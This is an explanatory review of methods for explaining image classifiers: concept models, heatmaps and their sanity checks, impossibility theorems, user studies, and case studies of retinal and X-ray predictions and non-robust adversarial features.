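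Longer lists of concepts are another remedy for leakage, because they leave out less of the information the model needs. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) builds the list without people having to write it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The method then names these features automatically and uses them as the concepts. With only five concepts per class, a model built this way told land birds from water birds with 82.8% accuracy. Some of the five concepts described the bird and others did not, so a person had to sort them by name before anyone could edit the model to rely on the bird. These edits are only as good as the automatic names, so the method still has the naming problem.

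### Should the model be readable from the start?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Rudin argues that explaining a trained network is the wrong goal when a decision matters. If an explanation always matched the network, it could replace the network; otherwise, it is sometimes false. For instance, the rules for men's and women's faces disagree with the network on about one face in eleven, and a user who has only the rules can't tell which faces those are. Rudin also rejects the assumption that a readable model has to be less accurate, and thinks people should look for an accurate readable model before settling for a black box.

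Rudin's argument is strong where the inputs already have names. The tree that TREPAN extracted for heart disease was less than three percentage points behind the network, and a hospital could use the tree instead. The evidence is less favourable for photographs. The joint bird model is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, but much of its accuracy depends on leakage, so it supports her argument less than it appears to. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the scores to local patches, the species information in them fell to roughly the level of the concepts themselves. A better list of concepts might narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown this for the birds.

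A more basic objection is that a concept bottleneck model explains only the step from "curved beak" to the species, while an ordinary deep network still performs the step from pixels to "curved beak". Rudin and her colleagues have also worked on this earlier step. Their network learns typical parts of objects and classifies a picture by how well it matches them, so an explanation might be "a wing and a beak, therefore a bird". But the network makes this comparison in a deep layer, and Saralajew and colleagues warn that positions in such a layer need not correspond to positions in the picture.

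A user can look at the photograph and check whether the beak is curved. A defender of these models could argue that this check is enough, since people cannot say how they recognise a curved beak either. That is fair if the score depends on the beak, but if it depends on the head or the whole bird, the user can confirm that the score is right and still be mistaken about why the model gave it.

### From extraction to hybrid designs

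Researchers have nevertheless moved towards building readable parts into the model. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use rules, logic or similar symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. They divide these into studies that extract symbols from a trained network, studies that use symbolic knowledge during training, and hybrids that have a symbolic part inside the model. ERIC belongs to the first group and concept bottleneck models to the hybrids.

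| Period | Extraction after training | Knowledge used in training | Hybrid designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| 2020–2022 | 37 | 18 | 46 |
| 2023–June 2025 | 35 | 42 | 69 |
| Total | 79 | 71 | 123 |

Stan and colleagues describe this as a shift from explaining black boxes to designing models that explain themselves. The last period is half a year shorter than the one before, and the number of extraction studies per year rose slightly between the two, but their share fell from 37% to 24%. The share of hybrids jumped after 2019 and has since stayed just under half, so most of the recent change comes from studies that use symbolic knowledge in training. Stan and colleagues also found few studies that tested explanations on people.

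Stan and colleagues report that rules extracted from image networks tend either to grow too long to read or to cover only a few cases, which explains the shift for photographs. A hybrid can have a short rule because its designers write the rule themselves.

However, writing a rule by hand does not guarantee that the network's concepts match the rule's terms. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a system for dashcam pictures in which a network detects pedestrians and red lights, and a fixed rule outputs "stop" exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Labelling every pedestrian and light is expensive, so developers often train such systems only on the final answer, "stop" or "go". If the network learns to report pedestrians as "red light" and red lights as "pedestrian", the rule still gives the right answer for every picture, because it treats the two alike, and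 nothing in the training would correct the mix-up. If someone then reused the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance would stop for red lights and drive on towards pedestrians.

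## Photographs with heatmaps: showing where the network looked

A rule about filters is only useful if someone can name the filters. Heatmaps avoid this problem because they mark areas of the photograph itself. For a photograph of a cardinal, a heatmap might colour the crest and beak red and the branches blue, and the reader can see what is in the red area. Heatmaps have largely replaced rules as the usual way to explain an image classifier. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) calls the methods that produce heatmaps attribution methods and describes them as the most commonly used in explainable AI.

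An attribution method gives each input a number that represents its influence on a particular output. Researchers have proposed many such methods, and they can give different numbers even for the same function of two inputs.

### Dividing up the output of a small function

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² · x₂ outputs 12 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3. How much of the 12 is due to each input?

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises the output by about 0.12, twelve times the change in x₁. Raising x₂ from 3 to 3.01 raises it by 0.04, four times the change in x₂. The gradient is therefore 12 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

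Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, here 0 for both inputs. The method moves both inputs in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, averages each slope along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that input moved. The average slope for x₁ is 4 and x₁ moves by 2, so x₁ receives a score of 8. The average slope for x₂ is 4/3 and x₂ moves by 3, so x₂ receives a score of 4.

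SHAP comes from a method for dividing a payment fairly among people who worked together. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0, and adding x₂ then raises it to 12. In the other order, adding x₁ raises it to 12. Each input therefore gets the average of 0 and 12, which is 6.

LIME fits a simple model to the function's behaviour around one input. It switches inputs on and off at random, records the outputs, and finds the weighted sum that matches them best. The four possible combinations here give outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 12. If all four count equally, the best fit is 6 for x₁ plus 6 for x₂ minus 3. This gives 9 instead of 12 when both inputs are on, so LIME's description is only approximate.

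| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12 | 4 | Effect of a very small change, per unit |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 4 | Share of the rise from 0 to 12 along a straight path |
| SHAP | 6 | 6 | Average contribution over all orders |
| LIME | 6 | 6 | Weights of the best-fitting sum |

These numbers are all correct, because each method measures something different. But a reader who sees only "x₁ is more important" or "both are equally important" can't tell what the method measured.

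### From two inputs to a photograph

A gradient map applies the slope calculation to every pixel. The network computes its score for a class, such as "cardinal". A backward pass through the layers finds how much that score would change if the red, green or blue value of any one pixel changed slightly. Training uses the same kind of backward pass to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The map usually shows the largest of the three slopes at each pixel, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

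Gradient maps often look like scattered dots, so researchers have tried to clean them up. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation produces sharp outlines by setting negative gradients to zero as it passes them backwards through the units.

Class activation mapping uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In the original version, the network averages each filter's grid of responses into one number, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages. The map's value at each grid position is the same weighted sum, applied to the filters' responses at that position. Suppose filter A has a weight of 2 in the score for "cardinal" and filter B has a weight of −1. Where A responds with 5 and B with 2, the map's value is 2 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 8. Where A responds with 1 and B with 4, it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2.

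The later version, Grad-CAM, also works on networks without the averaging step. It weights each filter by calculating how strongly the class score depends on that filter's responses and averaging over the grid. It then sets negative values to zero and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. The heatmap is a smooth blob because the last grid is often only 7 by 7, with each cell corresponding to 32 by 32 pixels.

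LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box. LIME divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original, and colours each patch by its weight. The weighted sum is a surrogate model, like TREPAN's trees, but for one photograph. An exact SHAP calculation would need the network's score for every combination of patches. Because 50 patches have about 10¹⁵ combinations, in practice SHAP uses a sample or blocks out groups of pixels.

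### A region without a property

Suppose the heatmap for the cardinal highlights the beak. The network may be responding to the beak's colour, its shape, or its contrast with the black feathers around it. The heatmap looks the same in all three cases, but changing the beak to yellow would change the network's answer in only some of them. Even a perfect heatmap therefore supports few predictions about how the network would respond if the photograph changed.

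A heatmap makes no predictions to compare with the network's, so researchers can't measure its fidelity as they do for extracted rules and have had to find other measures. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey, describes some that rate a heatmap by how well it overlaps the object in the picture, and others that track how far the network's score falls as the most important pixels are blanked out step by step. It adds that in many studies, researchers still judge heatmaps by eye.

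Overlap with what people find important is a doubtful measure of a heatmap, because the network may rely on something else. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), researchers trained a network to recognise how photographs are composed. The network's answers weakened far more when they deleted regions that people had marked than when they deleted random regions of the same area. But deleting some regions that matched people's choices less closely had an even larger effect.

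Deleting parts of a photograph tests the network directly, but a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall partly because the picture is unusual. The result also depends on what fills the holes, such as grey or blur.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging heatmaps by eye can be misleading. They compared several kinds of heatmap with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the heatmaps closely resembled that output, even though an edge detector uses no neural network.

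They reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change it. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 steps from the output layer down to the first layer, drawing new heatmaps after each step. They also tested smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too.

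With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the picture shows a white digit on black and the baseline is black, every background pixel gets a value of zero, so even a network with random weights produces a map in the shape of the digit.

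In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 2. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

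Later researchers accepted the idea behind the test but disputed what the results mean. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a digit image contains only the digit, and that ImageNet photographs often have one object in the centre. Maps from trained and random networks may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures containing two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the correct label. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso when the network had learned this task, but marked both objects when it had not. So the method's maps depend on the weights, at least for some tasks. Plain gradient maps also passed the test, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that it may be too easy a test to show differences between methods.

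*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems with these checks. First, noisy maps get good scores because two patterns of noise never look alike, even if the noise contains no information about the network. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and a region that the lower layers hardly respond to cannot matter much to the layers after them. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, its class scores stayed close to the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

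They also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. By this measure, guided backpropagation did considerably better than gradient maps and Integrated Gradients. This doesn't rule out that guided backpropagation acts like an edge detector, which might also do well because blurring the outlines of the main object would probably hurt most classifiers. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it this way, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

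### An impossibility theorem

A method can pass the randomisation test and still be useless for predicting what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods has this weakness. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. For the function with output 12, Integrated Gradients gives 8 + 4 and SHAP gives 6 + 6, so both add up to 12. The gradient gives 12 + 4 = 16, so it is not complete.
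- A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, it gives each input the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

People often choose SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they have both properties. But completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose two models each take a single input x, which is now 1, and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both models. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises A's output and, if the line continues, lowers B's.

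Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any input and any two behaviours, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying constant. They assume that the input can vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The class of models must also be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Under these assumptions, a user who sees only the attribution isn't guaranteed to tell the two behaviours apart any better than by tossing a coin. Raising an input with a positive attribution may lower the output, and an input with an attribution of zero may still affect it.

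The theorem shows that networks with misleading attributions exist, but training might rarely produce them. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which sometimes did much better on tables of named measurements, such as credit applications. On images of digits, clothes and small colour photographs, every method did about as well as guessing. But these image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, while people usually use heatmaps to find whole regions. The tests don't show that heatmaps are equally poor at finding a region that matters.

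The theorem also does not rule out some reliable methods. The gradient is correct for sufficiently small changes, and all the methods work if the model is a weighted sum. Another option is to change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the network's output doesn't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases where a network depends on a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

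*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for inputs that tend to vary together, as neighbouring pixels do. Equally good models can then rely on different inputs, and no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters most to someone who wants an explanation to survive retraining. A ranking that changes after retraining may still be accurate for each individual network.

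### Can people predict the network from its heatmaps?

Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps on 1,150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the test, so the heatmaps could help only if participants had learned something general about the network from them.

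Each participant saw one kind of heatmap or none. A control group saw maps of what stands out in a photograph, computed without the network, in case coloured pictures simply made people pay more attention. There were three tasks:

- A network told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. Half of its answers in the study were wrong, so knowing the animals was no help.
- Another network told apart the leaves of two plant families that do not differ in overall shape.
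- A third told kit foxes from red foxes, and was again wrong half the time.

The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round.

| Maps shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control maps | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient maps | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
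| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers one part of the picture at a time helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also helped significantly with the leaves, though the gains were smaller. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed there because they show which part of the image matters but not which feature of that part. A participant can recognise highlighted snow, but if a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, she still doesn't know whether the network is responding to their width, their outline or the colour of the fur. Their results support this, since the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the study had only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.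 Scores from deletion tests did not predict which maps would help people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted a network's answers correctly 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without. When Wan and colleagues asked people to find a network's mistake, heatmaps seem to have misled them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that the effects varied widely with the task, the images and the people.

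Many studies use an easier test than whether people can predict the network's behavior. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether a map gave them enough information and made them trust the answer. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had people mark regions of paintings and then rank maps by how well they matched those regions. A map can do well on either measure without being faithful, since people may like a map because it agrees with what they already believe.

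### Looking for shortcuts

The best argument for heatmaps is that they help people find shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as the snow behind an animal. A map can do this without explaining the whole decision, because it only has to draw someone's attention to the snow. She can then replace the snow with grass and run the network again to test whether the snow affects its answer, which the map alone can't establish.

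Researchers can check whether heatmaps point to the right place by planting a shortcut in the training pictures. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to training pictures so that a network could learn to associate it with dogs, then added the same patch to pictures of ships. The more common the patch was in training, the more of the maps' most strongly highlighted pixels fell inside it. This is good evidence that the maps can locate a shortcut, although the patch was compact and easy to see, and the researchers knew where it was.

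Shortcuts may appear in only some pictures, so someone who looks at a few heatmaps can easily miss them. A method called SpRAy groups the heatmaps of many pictures by similarity. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the groups can reveal different strategies the network uses, and a person can then inspect a few examples from each.

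Some uses of heatmaps don't require anyone to interpret them. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) trained networks to tell real pictures from computer-generated ones and added up the Integrated Gradients values for each image generator. The totals tended to be larger for generators whose pictures people found harder to recognise as fake. This makes the totals useful for measuring how realistic a generator's pictures look to people, even though they don't show what distinguishes fake pictures from real ones.

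Inspecting heatmaps works less well when people cannot see the shortcut. Networks can detect a patient's sex in chest X-rays and brain scans from cues that are invisible to people, as Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). Their method, OSCAR, uses correlations between heatmaps to find regions that may be involved in such a shortcut. This can narrow the search to part of a scan, but a doctor who looks there may still see nothing unusual. The same difficulty arises with heatmaps of retinal photographs.

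## Retinal photographs and X-rays: patterns that doctors cannot see

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for signs of disease. The picture shows a pale circle called the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and blood vessels branch out, and a darker area called the macula, which provides sharp central vision. Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from the picture, but some networks can. Explaining how one of these networks does it would teach ophthalmologists something new about the eye.

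### Sex from a photograph of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure and other characteristics. For sex, they measured success by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network. It was 0.97 in both groups of new patients they tested, which had 12,026 and 999 people. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% accuracy on equal numbers of men and women.

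Poplin and colleagues then made 100 heatmaps for each prediction. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the maps were meant to explain, ticked the structures that each map highlighted. The table shows the share of maps in which they agreed that a structure was highlighted. A map can highlight several structures.

| Prediction | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|
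| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Body-mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The result for blood pressure makes medical sense, since high pressure affects the vessels. The maps for sex were much less informative. They highlighted the disc and the vessels, which ophthalmologists examine in every photograph, but did not show whether the cue was a size, a shape or a colour. Poplin and colleagues also made the maps from smaller, less powerful networks, so the maps may not describe the network that reached 0.97.

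Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the AUC of 0.97. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes two networks that have since learned the task, one by Korot and colleagues with an AUC of 0.93 and one by Munk and colleagues with an AUC of 0.80. The region identified as important was the fovea, the centre of the macula, for Korot's network and the optic disc for Munk's. The networks may have learned different cues, or the methods used to identify the regions may be unreliable. The accuracy of Korot's network fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source, so some of what it had learned was probably specific to its training pictures.

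### From a region to a measurement

Yamashita and colleagues used properties that doctors already measure, such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour around it. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a follow-up by the same group, these measurements together predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.779. Women's photographs had higher green and blue values than men's, and showed more oval discs and one artery running closer to the fovea.

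Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, raised two objections to the work of Yamashita's group. First, the group tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant even if men's and women's eyes did not differ. Second, the measurements came from clinical knowledge, and a network might use something they don't measure.

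Delavari and colleagues instead took their ideas from a network, which they trained on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes after mirroring the right eyes to look like left ones. They used heatmaps and other visualisations of the network to think of 14 possible differences between the sexes that could be measured, but did not treat the visualisations as explanations.

They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, where nine showed a significant difference, and retested those nine on another 400, where five held up. In men's eyes:

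- the vessels have a greater total length;
- they have more branching points;
- they have more branches;
- they cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina;
- the area around the optic disc is darker.

The first four findings all describe a denser network of vessels, so the five may amount to only two independent differences. The darker area around the disc fits Yamashita's finding that women's photographs are brighter in green and blue.

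Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts and tested both groups on new photographs. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), both groups averaged 50% before the training and about 66% afterwards. This is better evidence that people can understand the description than a count of rules, because they used it to do something they could not do before.

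But the retests compared men's eyes with women's eyes, and did not examine the network. The five differences are real, and the network may use them, but it may also use others. Someone could test whether it uses one of them by darkening the area around the disc in a woman's photograph and checking whether the network's "male" score rises. The gap in accuracy also suggests that the list is incomplete, since 66% is well below the roughly 91% that an AUC of 0.97 implies. Some of the gap may exist because people judge vessel length less accurately by eye than a computer does, but even Yamashita's precise measurements correspond to only about 71%.

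As of 2026, researchers have shown that networks can predict sex from the retina and that men's and women's retinas differ in a few measurable ways, but not that these differences explain the networks' success. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind the predictions as still elusive, even with heatmaps and quantitative analysis.

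### Race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally believed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks' AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99, and stayed above 0.91 when each network was tested on the other two collections. Networks also learned to predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

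The researchers tested one possible explanation after another. Usually, they gave a simpler classifier only the information that might explain the result and checked how well it identified Black patients.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 and 0.61 in two collections |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
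| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas dimmed | 0.95 and 0.96 in two collections |

The last row shows a test of whether the networks relied on bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients. Bone is bright in an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues capped every pixel at 60% brightness, and the networks still succeeded. They concede that some bone may have remained visible.

Diagnoses alone predicted race poorly, and networks did just as well on patients with no disease. However, a network trained on a set with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. Gichoya and colleagues don't discuss this drop. It could have happened because balancing the groups usually means discarding many of the pictures, but disease may also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

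The researchers also altered the X-rays. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter removes broad shapes and leaves fine texture. Networks trained on either kind of picture could still predict race. Some of the high-pass pictures looked so empty that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The predictions were better than chance even at a resolution of four by four pixels.

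A network trained on high-pass pictures shows that fine texture contains information about race, but the original network may not have used that texture. Testing the original network on altered pictures, without retraining it, is better evidence of what it uses. When Gichoya and colleagues did this, the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with added noise and to between 0.64 and 0.72 with blurring. When they covered the regions that heatmaps highlighted, it fell to as low as 0.67. These regions therefore mattered, but the rest of the picture was still enough for better-than-chance predictions.

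Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested individual parts of the picture in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study. They divided each X-ray into nine equal parts and trained new networks with one part removed. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever part was missing. When they trained networks on a single part, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for parts in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row.

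They also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained a new output layer to predict race from its last hidden layer. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. This shows that the hidden layer contains information about race, but not that the network uses it in its diagnoses. The distinction matters because radiologists who can't see race in the picture might not notice if a network misdiagnosed patients of some races more often than others.

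### How the X-ray was taken

A network may identify a patient's race partly from traces of the X-ray equipment. If staff X-ray patients of one race more often in bed, with a portable machine, and that machine leaves a trace in the image, a network can learn to associate the trace with race.

Gichoya and colleagues considered this possibility and found that networks still did well when all the pictures came from one type of machine or one hospital. But settings can vary even on one machine. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that these settings affect the predictions, and that correcting for them reduces bias in diagnosis. Settings probably account for only part of the result, since the predictions also worked across hospitals and kinds of scan.

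Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels in each X-ray had each shade of grey and discarded the pixels' positions, which removed the shapes of the ribs, heart and lungs. The counts alone still gave some information about race. Both the body and the machine's settings affect these counts, so the result doesn't separate their effects, but it does show that part of the cue doesn't depend on shape.

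### A useful pattern that nobody can see

X-rays may contain a visible cue that radiologists have overlooked. An experiment on ordinary photographs removes most of this doubt, because the researchers built the training set so that the visible content did not help.

The experiment relies on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has changed very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these changes work because they alter patterns that really do help to classify pictures, but that people can't see. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

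E[y·f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. This means that the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A useful feature is robust if

E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0,

where the minimum is over all small changes δ to the picture. A robust feature still points to the right class, on average, after someone has made the most damaging small change. A feature that is useful but not robust helps on ordinary pictures and can mislead on altered ones.

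A made-up example shows how a pattern can be both useful and invisible. Suppose each of the 150,528 inputs of a colour photograph is higher on average in class A than in class B by one hundredth of its standard deviation, and the inputs vary independently. A classifier that uses one input is right 50.2% of the time, while one that adds up all the inputs is right 97% of the time. Lowering every input in the class A pictures by one hundredth of its standard deviation, and raising every input in the class B pictures by the same amount, leaves the pictures looking the same but reduces the second classifier's accuracy to 3%.

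Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns:

1. They trained an ordinary network on photographs.
2. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and picked another class at random, for example "cat".
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the network answered "cat".
4. They saved the picture with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. They repeated this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

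To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels. In another version, each class is given the label of one fixed other class, so every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from the visible content of these photographs would call ordinary dogs cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
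| Original photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Even when trained on fixed wrong labels, the new network was right more than four times as often, although everything a person could see in its training pictures was paired with the wrong class. The invisible patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs.

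### Objections to the experiment

Goh objected that the small changes might also carry some visible content. Changing a picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat could make it look very slightly like a cat to a person too, and a new network could learn from thousands of such hints. He found that this effect can account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. The objection is weaker for the results with fixed wrong labels, because the dog in the picture is a much stronger cue than any hint of a cat, and a network that relied on it would label real dogs as cats.

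Nakkiran showed that the explanation does not cover all adversarial examples. He made changes to pictures that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on the altered pictures learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful invisible patterns are one cause.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes calling these patterns "useful". If they were as useful as the visible ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone, not just how to assign labels. This objection is about how widely the patterns help. An ordinary classifier can still rely on them, which is what matters for explanation.

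People may also see more than Ilyas and colleagues assume. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them. But they had to choose from a list of labels, so a correct guess does not show that they could find the pattern unaided or describe it.

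### Redrawing the picture

One way to look for an unknown cue is to alter a photograph until the network changes its answer, then compare the two pictures. Unlike a heatmap, the comparison can show what changed as well as where. Altering the photograph also directly tests how the network responds to the change.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows why it doesn't work to simply search for the smallest edit to a photograph that switches the network's answer from "female" to "male". The search will usually find a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and the original and edited photographs will look identical.

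Researchers usually address this by using a generative network, which learns to produce pictures like those in its training set, to allow only realistic changes. For a retina, such a network might compress a photograph into a few hundred numbers and redraw it from them. A program adjusts these numbers, instead of the pixels, until the classifier's output changes, then redraws the eye. If the area around the disc gets darker in most of the redrawn eyes, the darkening may be a cue the classifier uses, and researchers can measure it in new patients.

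Redrawn pictures can still mislead. If darker discs and denser vessels tend to occur together, the generative network will probably change both, though only one may matter to the classifier. The redrawn picture may also contain invisible changes, and these may have changed the answer. Researchers can check for this by making only the visible change to the original photograph and running the classifier again. If the answer stays the same, the visible change is not a sufficient explanation.

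### A missing name or nothing to name

A pattern that a network relies on may have gone unnamed for one of two different reasons. The first is that it is simple but was overlooked, like the greater length of the blood vessels in men's eyes. A single number can describe such a pattern, and people can learn to judge it. Better tools and more careful measurement can turn it into explanatory knowledge.

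Or the pattern may consist of thousands of tiny differences, as in the made-up example with 150,528 inputs. Its complete description is a list of 150,528 weights, which is accurate, but a person can't learn anything from reading it. A shorter list would describe the pattern poorly, as Frosst and Hinton argued of networks that add up many weak regularities. Naming the whole pattern would not help either, since nobody could recognise it in a picture.

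Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They add that methods for making explanations look cleaner may hide the patterns. They propose changing the training instead. They produced a set of photographs that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes to images, and a new network trained on this set was much harder to fool. The new network may be easier to explain, but the original one remains unexplained.

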